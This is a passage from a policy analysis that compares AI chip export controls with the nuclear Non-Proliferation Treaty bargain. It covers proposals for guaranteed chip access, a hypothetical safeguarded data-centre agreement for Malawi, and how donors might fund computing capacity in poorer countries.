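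The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned the offer into a general bargain. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how they use it. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to help one another develop it, with regard for the needs of developing areas. This duty to help is less specific than the export restriction because it sets no quantity, price or deadline.

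Nuclear suppliers changed their terms when it suited them. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran short of capacity to enrich uranium and stopped guaranteeing fuel for some reactors that foreign customers had ordered, including Brazil's. Brazil turned to West Germany the next year and later learned to enrich uranium itself. The United States had also agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress passed a stricter export law in 1978, American deliveries stopped, and France took over as supplier in 1982.

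Neither Brazil nor India belonged to the NPT then, so these cases don't show that anyone broke Article IV. South Korea, a member with money and an American alliance, got reactors and built an industry on them. Poorer members mostly got help using nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and South Africa still has the only nuclear power station in sub-Saharan Africa. The treaty gave countries a right to buy, which is worth little without the money. In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to sell to India although it had never joined the treaty, which must have displeased countries that had accepted full inspections to get the same access.

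The Pakistani essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) compares nuclear expertise to property that Washington leased out, keeping the right to end the lease. The comparison fits Tarapur well but Pakistan less well, because Pakistan was building a bomb, and the bargain includes cutting off countries that do so.

The IAEA's fuel bank is a more serious attempt at a guarantee. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA says could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. The agency's board approved it in 2010, the storage building opened in 2017, and the uranium arrived in 2019. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates contributed $150 million.

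Under the IAEA's published conditions, a country can apply if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot find another seller. It must have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force, a clean finding in the latest safeguards report and no open dispute before the board. It pays the full cost of restocking the bank, and it may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors.

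A country that has quarrelled with Washington can therefore still get fuel if it has kept to its inspection agreement, because the IAEA owns the stock and applies criteria known in advance. It is hard to tell how much this reassures anyone. As far as public records show, no country had drawn on the bank by 2025, and an American official quoted by World Nuclear News said the bank "is not the first place you go to for nuclear fuel".

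### What the AI proposals promise

O'Keefe (2024) adapts Eisenhower's bargain to AI in *Chips for Peace*. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the NPT. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of access in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper for the T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 also contained such an offer.

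| Scheme | Who promises what | Who verifies | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI; those that gain most from it share the benefits | An international body, other members, and powerful states' own intelligence | Expulsion, and loss of frontier chips and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Exporting states sell large quantities of top chips only to countries with certified AI regulation | A new International AI Agency | Exporters withhold chips until the country complies |
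| T7 guarantees | The G7 guarantees access to compute, data, models and platforms | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Diffusion rule | Washington raises a country's chip cap by up to 100 per cent; its government aligns certain policies | BIS | Either government can end the deal, and BIS may then withdraw operators' authorisations |

O'Keefe would let poorer members choose among several benefits, including subsidised use of frontier models, reserved capacity for running models, training and cash. He worries that a country might collect chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Reserved capacity in somebody else's data centre avoids this because the supplier can switch it off, but it leaves the country as dependent as any other cloud customer. A poor member that breaks the safety rules loses its access, but O'Keefe mentions no penalty specific to a rich member that shares less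 than it promised. He wants recipient countries to lead the design of the benefits, so they could ask for such a penalty.

*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, supports the plan but asks what the United States would gain from it. It recommends offering membership to countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. That criterion makes strategic sense, but it would favour India and Brazil over Malawi.

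Belfield's agreement would start with a registry of top chips, which might need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits would come next, followed by security features built into the chips. Exporters would refuse chips to countries outside the scheme only in the last phase. Belfield wants to leave small-scale computing mostly alone, so the agreement would probably neither restrict a modest university cluster nor guarantee it anything. Even a large buyer in a compliant country would be allowed to import chips but would have no right to delivery.

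One chip feature Belfield discusses, "remote enforcement", slows down or stops a chip unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate from an outside party. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it should also worry buyers. A ministry that had bought its own chips to be safe from a foreign shutdown would be exposed to one again.

Bioni and colleagues come closest to what such a ministry needs, proposing binding access rights and clauses that keep services running during a dispute. But they don't say who would qualify or how anyone would enforce the guarantee. Their separate recommendation for the Global South offers investment, knowledge transfer and partnerships instead of guaranteed access. They also ask for no particular safeguards in return for access.

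The diffusion rule was the most concrete of the four. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that governments could double their cap, to 100,000 advanced GPUs, by aligning their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Licence applications within a country's allocation would have had a presumption of approval. But the list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, and four months later the agency announced that it would drop the whole scheme. Few poor countries lost anything by this, because a country that wants 1,000 chips gains nothing when its limit rises from 50,000 to 100,000.

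Since then Washington has mostly bargained with countries that have something to trade. In November 2025 it approved chips for the Emirati company G42 and the same amount for the Saudi company HUMAIN, according to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Daily Perspective's *Trump Weaponises AI Chips as Global Bargaining Tool* (2026) reports that a March 2026 draft rule would have required talks between governments and investment in American infrastructure for deployments of more than 200,000 GPUs. Pax Silica, a US-led group of partners in the AI supply chain, also seems to choose members for their capabilities, as the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* observes. The Commerce Department's AI export programme gives licensing priority to approved packages of American technology, but the International Trade Administration warns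 that this "does not guarantee" a licence.

### A public data centre in Malawi

A bargain for a poor country could be much smaller and more definite. Suppose Malawi wants one public data centre for its universities, hospitals and ministries, and signs a ten-year agreement with the United States on these terms:

- Malawi can import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 7.9 million a year without a licence. This is 1 per cent of the diffusion rule's basic country allocation.
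- Every chip answers a location check once a day.
- An independent auditor counts the chips each year, can visit unannounced, and sees who the customers are and how much each one uses. Companies from arms-embargoed countries cannot be customers.
- The centre has 30 days to explain a missing chip. Unexplained losses come off the next year's allowance, and if they exceed 5 per cent of the chips, imports stop until an arbitrator has heard the case.
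- Washington must give two years' notice before ending the agreement, and must let through orders that Malawi has already placed.

The first year's allowance would cover 500 H100s or about 140 B300s. By the earlier estimate, a chatbot with ten million users needs around 450 chips, so the centre could run a national service from the start, but it couldn't build a frontier model. After five years Malawi might have the equivalent of 2,500 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would take more than three years to perform the 10²⁶ calculations that the diffusion rule used as its threshold.

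The allowance should rise each year with the performance of the best chip on sale. If it were fixed in TPP for ten years, and the best chips kept doubling in performance every 1.43 years, it would cover about one of them by the end of the agreement.

For the location check, a trusted computer in Lilongwe sends each chip a random number and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 9,600 kilometres away, would take at least 96 milliseconds. Belfield considers this method harder to fool than GPS. It doesn't show who is using the chip, so the auditor has to see the customer records. Counting the hardware is easy, because 500 H100s fit in 63 servers.

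If every safeguard failed and the whole first-year allowance went to China, China would gain less than a thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered there by the end of 2025. The November 2026 rule is looser in one respect, because Malawi could rent the entire first-year centre to Alibaba without reaching the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

BIS has already written most of the paperwork for such an exchange. The diffusion rule's small-order exemption required the buyer to sign a short certificate and the seller to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. BIS deleted these provisions in November, but it could revive them and add the location checks and audits.

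Malawi might not want the deal, because its suppliers need no licence in December 2026. The agreement would only protect it if the Commerce Secretary used the power to add it to the list, and accepting inspectors for that may look like a poor trade. Laos would gain more because its suppliers do need licences, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would gain most because BIS presumes it will refuse them. But Washington is least likely to offer the deal to the countries that would gain most, since the diffusion rule's small-order exemption left out arms-embargoed countries such as the DRC.

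The United States may also get some of the safeguards without promising access in return. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, buyers will have to accept location tracking or stock checks anyway, and their governments will have less to bargain with.

### Could Washington keep its word?

After the Commerce Department's 90-minute order to Anthropic in June 2026, Malawi would reasonably ask whether a promise of two years' notice means anything.

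An allowance made only by regulation would be easy to withdraw, since the Bureau of Industry and Security can change its rules within days, as it did in November. An agreement signed by the president would be somewhat firmer, but a later president could end it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and normally lets either side leave. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a regulation, but Congress can repeal its own laws. It can also override earlier promises, as its 1978 law did with the promise to fuel Tarapur.

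Nothing can bind the United States completely, but Malawi could protect itself against a broken promise by asking for three years' allowance at the start. If the United States later ended the agreement, Malawi would still have 1,500 H100s and would lose only replacements and additional chips. O'Keefe fears this kind of outcome, in which a partner keeps shared assets after leaving an agreement, but so few chips would pose only a slight risk to the United States.

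A group of countries could also set up a compute bank. This would have to be a working data centre in a neutral country, run by an international body. It would sell capacity to ordinary customers and give priority to any member that had met its safeguards and lost its supply. A warehouse like the one in Kazakhstan wouldn't work, because at the present rate of progress a chip stored for three years would have less than a quarter of the speed of a new one.

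American export law would still apply to the bank's chips, since the foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips worldwide, so the United States would have to agree in advance not to veto particular members. It accepted something similar when it helped pay for a nuclear fuel bank whose criteria the IAEA applies. But Washington has little leverage over uranium, which several other countries sell, and it may be less willing to give up the leverage it has over chips.

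### Safeguards a small state can afford

The diffusion rule's conditions for large authorised operators would have been far too demanding for a centre like Malawi's. An operator had to pass a yearly audit against the US government's cloud security standard and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. The equipment condition would have been hard to meet because Huawei has built much of Africa's telecoms network.

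Certification to that standard usually costs an American cloud company more than $1 million. A cost of $1 million is 5 per cent of the price of 500 chips at $40,000 each, but nearly 40 per cent of the price of a 64-chip university cluster. Countries also need staff who can run their own export controls, and small governments have few to spare.

Most of these costs are avoidable. The strictest security rules exist largely to protect secret model weights, which a centre running open-weight models does not have. The IAEA faced the same problem in the 1970s and created a "small quantities protocol", which excuses countries with very little nuclear material from most routine inspections. Chip safeguards could similarly require only a location check and an annual count for centres below a certain size. Neighbouring countries could share an auditor. Malawi would still need about $20 million a year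 for the chips, plus the money to run them.

### Two classes of state

The critics' comparison between the chip tiers and the NPT also applies to these bargains. Belfield concedes that people could attack his agreement for unfairly dividing countries by whether they are allowed a dangerous capability. Richer countries could resent such divisions too. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted by their place in the diffusion rule's middle tier.

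A chip agreement can avoid the NPT's worst feature, its permanently closed group of nuclear-weapon states. In Belfield's scheme, any country can qualify by regulating frontier AI, and a country that loses its place can regain it. He and O'Keefe would also impose duties on powerful countries. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open all their civilian plants to inspectors, but every member of Chips for Peace would have to regulate its own AI companies.

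This makes the proposals fairer but less likely to be adopted. The United States has no federal law that sets safety standards for frontier models, so on a strict reading it would fail Belfield's test and could not import large numbers of Nvidia's chips from Taiwan. The diffusion rule's offer was easier for Washington to make because the other government took on nearly all the new duties. The Malawian agreement has the same flaw, since auditors would visit sites in Lilongwe but not in Virginia. Applying the same checks to American-owned data centres in Africa would reduce the unfairness at little cost and help to find diverted chips.

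### Where chips differ from reactor fuel

O'Keefe warns that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than the highly enriched uranium to which he compares them. This strengthens the case for generous access but makes inspection harder. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, and a country that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb needs further plants that are hard to hide, whereas it needs only different software to misuse a chip. Belfield describes a remote test that shows whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing, and O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether reliable monitoring is possible at an acceptable cost. For a centre of 500 chips, the main safeguard is the limit on quantity, since no software would let it train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

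Cutting off supplies also works differently for chips than for nuclear fuel. A typical power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two to keep running, while a data centre can run for several years without new chips, though it becomes slower relative to others. Belfield counts this as an advantage for enforcement, because companies at the frontier have to keep buying. But a hospital that is happy with a three-year-old model has much less to fear from a cutoff, so the threat is weakest against the modest users who most need guaranteed access.

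The biggest difference is the number of suppliers. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on between one and three companies. This concentration lets the United States enforce a chip agreement very effectively, but it is also why a buyer should be wary of relying on the American promise. India could turn to France when American fuel stopped coming, whereas Malawi would have to turn to Huawei if it lost access to American chips.

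## Funding computing capacity alongside the controls

The hypothetical agreement for Malawi would let the country import 500 H100s a year, but someone would still have to pay the $20 million they cost. Several groups have therefore proposed benefit sharing, which means deliberately extending AI's benefits, including compute, to countries that would otherwise miss out on them.

### Chips, subscriptions or cash

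*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three things governments or AI companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. The best choice depends on what the giver wants to achieve.

Donors who want developing countries to make their own decisions about AI have good reason to give resources such as chips, data and training. An Ethiopian university with its own compute could build a medical model in Amharic that no company in California would find worth building. But chips are of little use to a university without engineers, and chips are easier to misuse than a monitored online service.

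Access to models is a quicker way to help an economy grow, because businesses can use a model without knowing how to train one. Price is still an obstacle. In early 2025, a million tokens of input and a million of output from a leading Claude model cost $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9 per cent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. They noted that prices were falling fast, which is true for a given quality of answer, but the same number of tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 costs $48, or about 45 per cent of the monthly output per person they used for Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount.

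Cash is the most flexible option, since a government could spend it on clinics if it needed those more than AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Poor countries would get nothing until a company passed that threshold, and shareholders might resist. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

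A government might also share any of the three to win allies, for example in enforcing export controls. This motive is probably the most likely to persuade Washington to pay. But a government acting on it would favour countries that have something to offer in return, and the poorest often don't.

The Oxford framework that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues propose in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) has three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It gives safety a larger role than GovAI does, which treats that spread mainly as a risk of sharing.

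The same Oxford group published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* in September 2026. Think tanks had already urged the G20, the group of large economies, to act. In 2024, T20 Brasil called for a G20 agreement on governing compute. In 2025, T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* suggested that the G20 agree on how to value donations of compute, data and expert time.

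The unit matters because a cloud company that donates credits can value them at list prices that few large customers pay. Financial markets now have a better unit. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes futures contracts, announced in May 2026, that use a standard unit equal to one H100 working for an hour on 16-bit numbers. Donors could report their gifts in the same unit.

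### Pledges and payments

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) lists the main public and charitable commitments to AI in developing countries, as do Dennis and colleagues.

| Initiative | Sum | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund (2025) | $60 billion | A proposal by leaders at a summit in Kigali |
| Current AI (2025) | $400 million | Initial endowment for open datasets, tools and infrastructure |
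| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | $100 million | American-led pledges for training and access |
| AI programmes in Africa (2023) | $100 million | Commitment by Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners |
| Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub (2025) | $7.5 million | Pledge with the Gates Foundation for health, farming and education |

The Africa AI Fund accounts for 99 per cent of the total, and it is only a proposal. The other four come to about $608 million. That would buy about 15,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, but much of the money is for data, software and training.

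Companies have promised more. Microsoft said it would invest $300 million in South Africa and $1.7 billion in Indonesia. (Velasco and colleagues also list $14.7 billion for Brazil, but Microsoft announced that sum in reais, and it was worth about $2.7 billion.) These are commercial investments, which Microsoft expects to recover from its customers.

The United Nations has no budget for compute on this scale. In 2025 the Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI, a platform to coordinate donors, and a scheme to match gifts of compute or expertise with countries that need them. He suggested starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. At $40,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, less than 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

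Development banks have so far found it easier to finance data centre buildings than the chips inside them. In 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, committed $100 million in loans to Raxio, which builds data centres in countries such as Ethiopia, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Raxio removes a real obstacle by supplying space, power and cooling, but its customers bring their own servers, so somebody else has to buy the AI chips.

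Long loans are also a bad match for chips. World Bank credits to the poorest countries have commonly run for 38 years, with no repayment of principal for the first six. A government that bought chips with such a credit could scrap them before repaying any principal. It would make more sense to finance the building and power lines with loans and the chips with grants.

Velasco and colleagues studied nine global funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, for lessons in how to run an AI fund. They recommend that no contributor hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, that donors replenish the fund every three to five years, and that it keep a reserve covering 12 months of spending. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these lessons on AI. They also recommend a first round of funding that usually lasts 12 months, which looks wrong for data centres. That is reasonable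 for a training course, but no sensible operator would start a two-year construction project with funding for only one year.

### India's subsidised chips

India has done more than any donor to fund computing capacity. In March 2024 its government approved ₹103.7 billion (then about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, including about ₹45.6 billion for compute. Private companies own the chips and bid to supply them. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the price for approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies, who have been renting GPUs for about ₹65 ($0.70) an hour.

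The government therefore pays only for hours that somebody uses, and the private owners bear the cost of idle chips. At a full price of about ₹115 an hour and a subsidy of ₹46, the compute budget would cover the subsidy on nearly a billion GPU-hours, enough to run the pool's 38,000 GPUs around the clock for about three years.

Actual spending has been slower. The government first budgeted ₹20 billion for the whole mission in the financial year 2025–26, then cut its estimate to ₹8 billion. The largest early beneficiary was Sarvam, which received access to 4,096 H100s and a subsidy of about ₹1 billion to train Indian-language models. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "value capture", in which public spending on compute mainly benefits private interests. Sarvam's case shows why this is hard to avoid, since training a large model takes thousands of chips and few organisations other than companies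 can use that many well.

India might also share its compute abroad. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes a public hub, built on India's national supercomputers, that would give partner countries compute credits and train their developers. One of those supercomputers, PARAM Siddhi-AI, has 336 A100s, equivalent to about 106 H100s, so the hub would soon need newer machines. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, an account of a session in February 2026, describes a similar proposal, a sharing platform called Maitri.

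A hub in India would have a large advantage for countries such as Laos, because Indian buyers generally need no American licence and a Laotian university could use the chips over the internet without importing any.

### Machines that several countries share

Europe already shares computers in this way. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, cost about €200 million, including several years of operation. The European Union paid half, and a group of countries paid the rest. Half of the computing time goes to users across Europe, and the contributing countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. Estonia, one of the contributors, can therefore use a far larger machine than it would sensibly buy alone.

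Poorer regions have built much less computing capacity. Latam-GPT, an open language model led by Chile's national AI centre with partners across Latin America, planned a cluster of 12 servers with eight H200s each at the University of Tarapacá. Those 96 chips are useful for research, but a chatbot with ten million users would need more than four times as many.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a much larger project, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. "Bridge powers", mid-sized economies with money and expertise, would build frontier AI together so that they depend less on the United States and China. Brazil might conceivably join, but Malawi would have little to contribute and would benefit only if the members chose to share.

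Another model is Gavi, which a panel discussed in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*. Gavi buys vaccines for many poor countries at once, and its large, predictable orders encouraged new manufacturers and brought down prices. A compute alliance would have less bargaining power, because Nvidia can already sell nearly everything it makes and an order for 10,000 chips would make little difference to it. Pooling would still help poor countries keep the chips in use and share scarce engineers.

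### American export finance

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government helps sell approved packages abroad with loans, guarantees and other support from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) and the Development Finance Corporation.

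Most of this is credit, which the customer must repay. EXIM's governing law requires a reasonable assurance of repayment, and roughly half of low-income countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. A low-income country is therefore unlikely to get a large package unless a donor pays for it. The order reserves no share for poor countries. EXIM's earlier funding was modest. Dennis and colleagues report that it authorised nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. That would pay for about 200 chips with their servers.

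The packages also tie a buyer to American companies at every level. A ministry that wanted Nvidia's chips for an open-weight Chinese model, or a model from its own university, would have little use for the rest of the package.

### What 10,000 chips would cost

Suppose donors paid for a regional facility in East Africa with 10,000 H100s. The chip price comes from Heim. The figure of $40,000 for a chip with its server and networking is in the middle of Woodward and Rogoyski's range for a large cluster. The building cost is based on the 2025 US average from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, about $11.7 million per megawatt. The electricity price, repair rate and staffing are assumptions.

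| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $30,000 each | $300 million |
| Servers, networking and storage | $10,000 per chip | $100 million |
| Building, electrical and cooling equipment | 12.75 megawatts of computing equipment | $150 million |
| Electricity | 16 megawatts including cooling, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $105 million |
| Repairs and spare parts | 4 per cent of the hardware's price each year | $80 million |
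| Staff | 60 people at $50,000 a year | $15 million |
| **Total** | | **$750 million** |

This comes to $150 million a year, or $15,000 per chip. Newer hardware would be cheaper. About 61 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each would match the 10,000 H100s on the kinds of arithmetic common in training. At the price in Megaspeed's order, nearly $3.5 million a rack, they would cost about $213 million instead of $400 million. That would lower the total to around $530 million, before any saving on electricity.

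The subsidy per user depends on how people use the chips. At the original $750 million, if the chips are busy 60 per cent of the time, each useful chip-hour costs about $2.85. A research group that uses eight chips for 104 days needs about 20,000 chip-hours. If it pays 70 cents for each, as in India, it contributes $14,000 and the donors contribute about $43,000. The facility could serve some 2,600 such groups a year.

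A chatbot reaches far more people per dollar. The national chatbot described earlier needs about 450 chips for its ten million users. Those chips would cost the facility $6.75 million a year, or 68 cents per user, even if users paid nothing.

All of this assumes enough demand. At the February 2026 session, Africa's need was estimated at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, which about 475 chips could supply at 60 per cent use. That estimate must leave out most large public services, since the chatbot alone would use nearly four million hours. But if it were right, the 10,000 chips would be idle 97 per cent of the time and each useful hour would cost $60. Renting 2.5 million hours at $3 an hour would cost $7.5 million a year.

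Donors would do better to pay for cloud time first and build only when regular users could keep the chips busy more than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that level, this facility costs less than renting at $3. T20 South Africa similarly recommends donor-backed cloud access first and countries' own infrastructure later.

Chips become outdated, which is another reason to start small. If chips keep improving at the present rate, about 900 new ones would match the whole facility after five years. The old chips could still run a farming chatbot, but the donors would need to have found the money to replace them by then.

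### Who would get the money?

The countries that most need funding are mostly different from those that the controls burden most. Velasco and colleagues design their scheme for low- and lower-middle-income countries. None of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 qualifies, because Singapore is rich and the World Bank classes the other four as upper-middle-income. Kenya and Nigeria would qualify, but their buyers generally don't need a licence.

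A fund for the poorest countries would therefore narrow the compute divide, for example through a grant to Kenya, but it would not compensate Brazil for the burden of the controls. A quick licence for its government supercomputer would help Brazil more. Laos, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have the best claim to both funding and quick licences, because they are poor enough to qualify for the fund and their suppliers need licences.

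The regional facility could help some of them without new licences. If it were in Kenya, its location alone would not currently require its suppliers to get a licence, and Congolese companies could use it remotely. But the November rule would count their use towards a combined limit of roughly 760 H100s for all customers from arms-embargoed countries, so the facility would have to monitor that total.

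### Does sharing deepen dependence?

Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij argue in Tech Policy Press that benefit sharing may reproduce the dependence it is meant to remedy. They expect the United States and China to use benefit sharing to compete for influence, much as they use foreign aid. They also point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but often received little of the resulting medicine.

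The best-known case is Indonesia, which stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, the World Health Organization's members agreed on a system under which vaccine makers sign contracts promising a share of their production in a pandemic. The case supports Wiaterek and Snoeij's complaint, but it also shows that poorer countries can sometimes win binding terms when they have something companies need, as Indonesia did.

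Most poor countries have less to withhold in AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain on their behalf because AI companies want access to its enormous market. India might do so, but its government could just as easily settle for a good deal for itself.

Dennis and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility, in which a powerful state could restrict trade in a technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. The diffusion rule came close to this with its offer to double the caps of cooperative governments. When a country thanks the United States for access to chips, the United States may only have removed an obstacle it created.

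A donor can also break its promise, which may leave the recipient worse off than if it had never relied on help. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and many health programmes lost their funding within weeks. A data centre would be somewhat less vulnerable to a donor's withdrawal if donors paid for the chips and building at the start. The regional facility would then need about $40 million a year to run. If no donor supplied more than a fifth of that, one withdrawal would leave a gap of up to $8 million a year, which a 12-month reserve could cover for five years, though the reserve could not replace an American export licence for the next generation of chips.

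### Electricity, training and security

Some of this money might do more good elsewhere. A rural grid connection in Africa can cost $750, and at that price $750 million would connect a million homes. A family can use electricity for light, refrigeration and a phone whether or not it uses AI. Dennis and colleagues also recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications for health, farming and education, because these carry little risk and are useful even if more ambitious plans fail. They note that in sub-Saharan Africa, 47 per cent of city dwellers have internet access, compared with only 12 per cent of people in the countryside. A free chatbot would therefore not reach most of the farmers who might benefit from it.

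The comparison is less clear for small purchases. Sixty-eight cents a year for each chatbot user is cheap if the answers are good, and the same money would not pay for anyone's electricity. Training is also worth less when graduates leave because they have no machines to work on. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. A few hundred chips at a good university might persuade some to stay, but there would probably be too few people able to use 10,000.

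Shared facilities also need protection against diversion. Ten thousand chips are worth $300 million, and losing them all to China would add about 1.5 per cent to the computing power smuggled there through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. A single site holding all the chips is easier to guard than 156 university clusters of 64 chips each.

Misuse over the network would be harder to spot. A research group could resell its subsidised hours to a Chinese company for several times the 70 cents an hour it paid. The operator would have to check who its users were, limit how much each could use, and investigate any small department that suddenly requested 500 chips around the clock.
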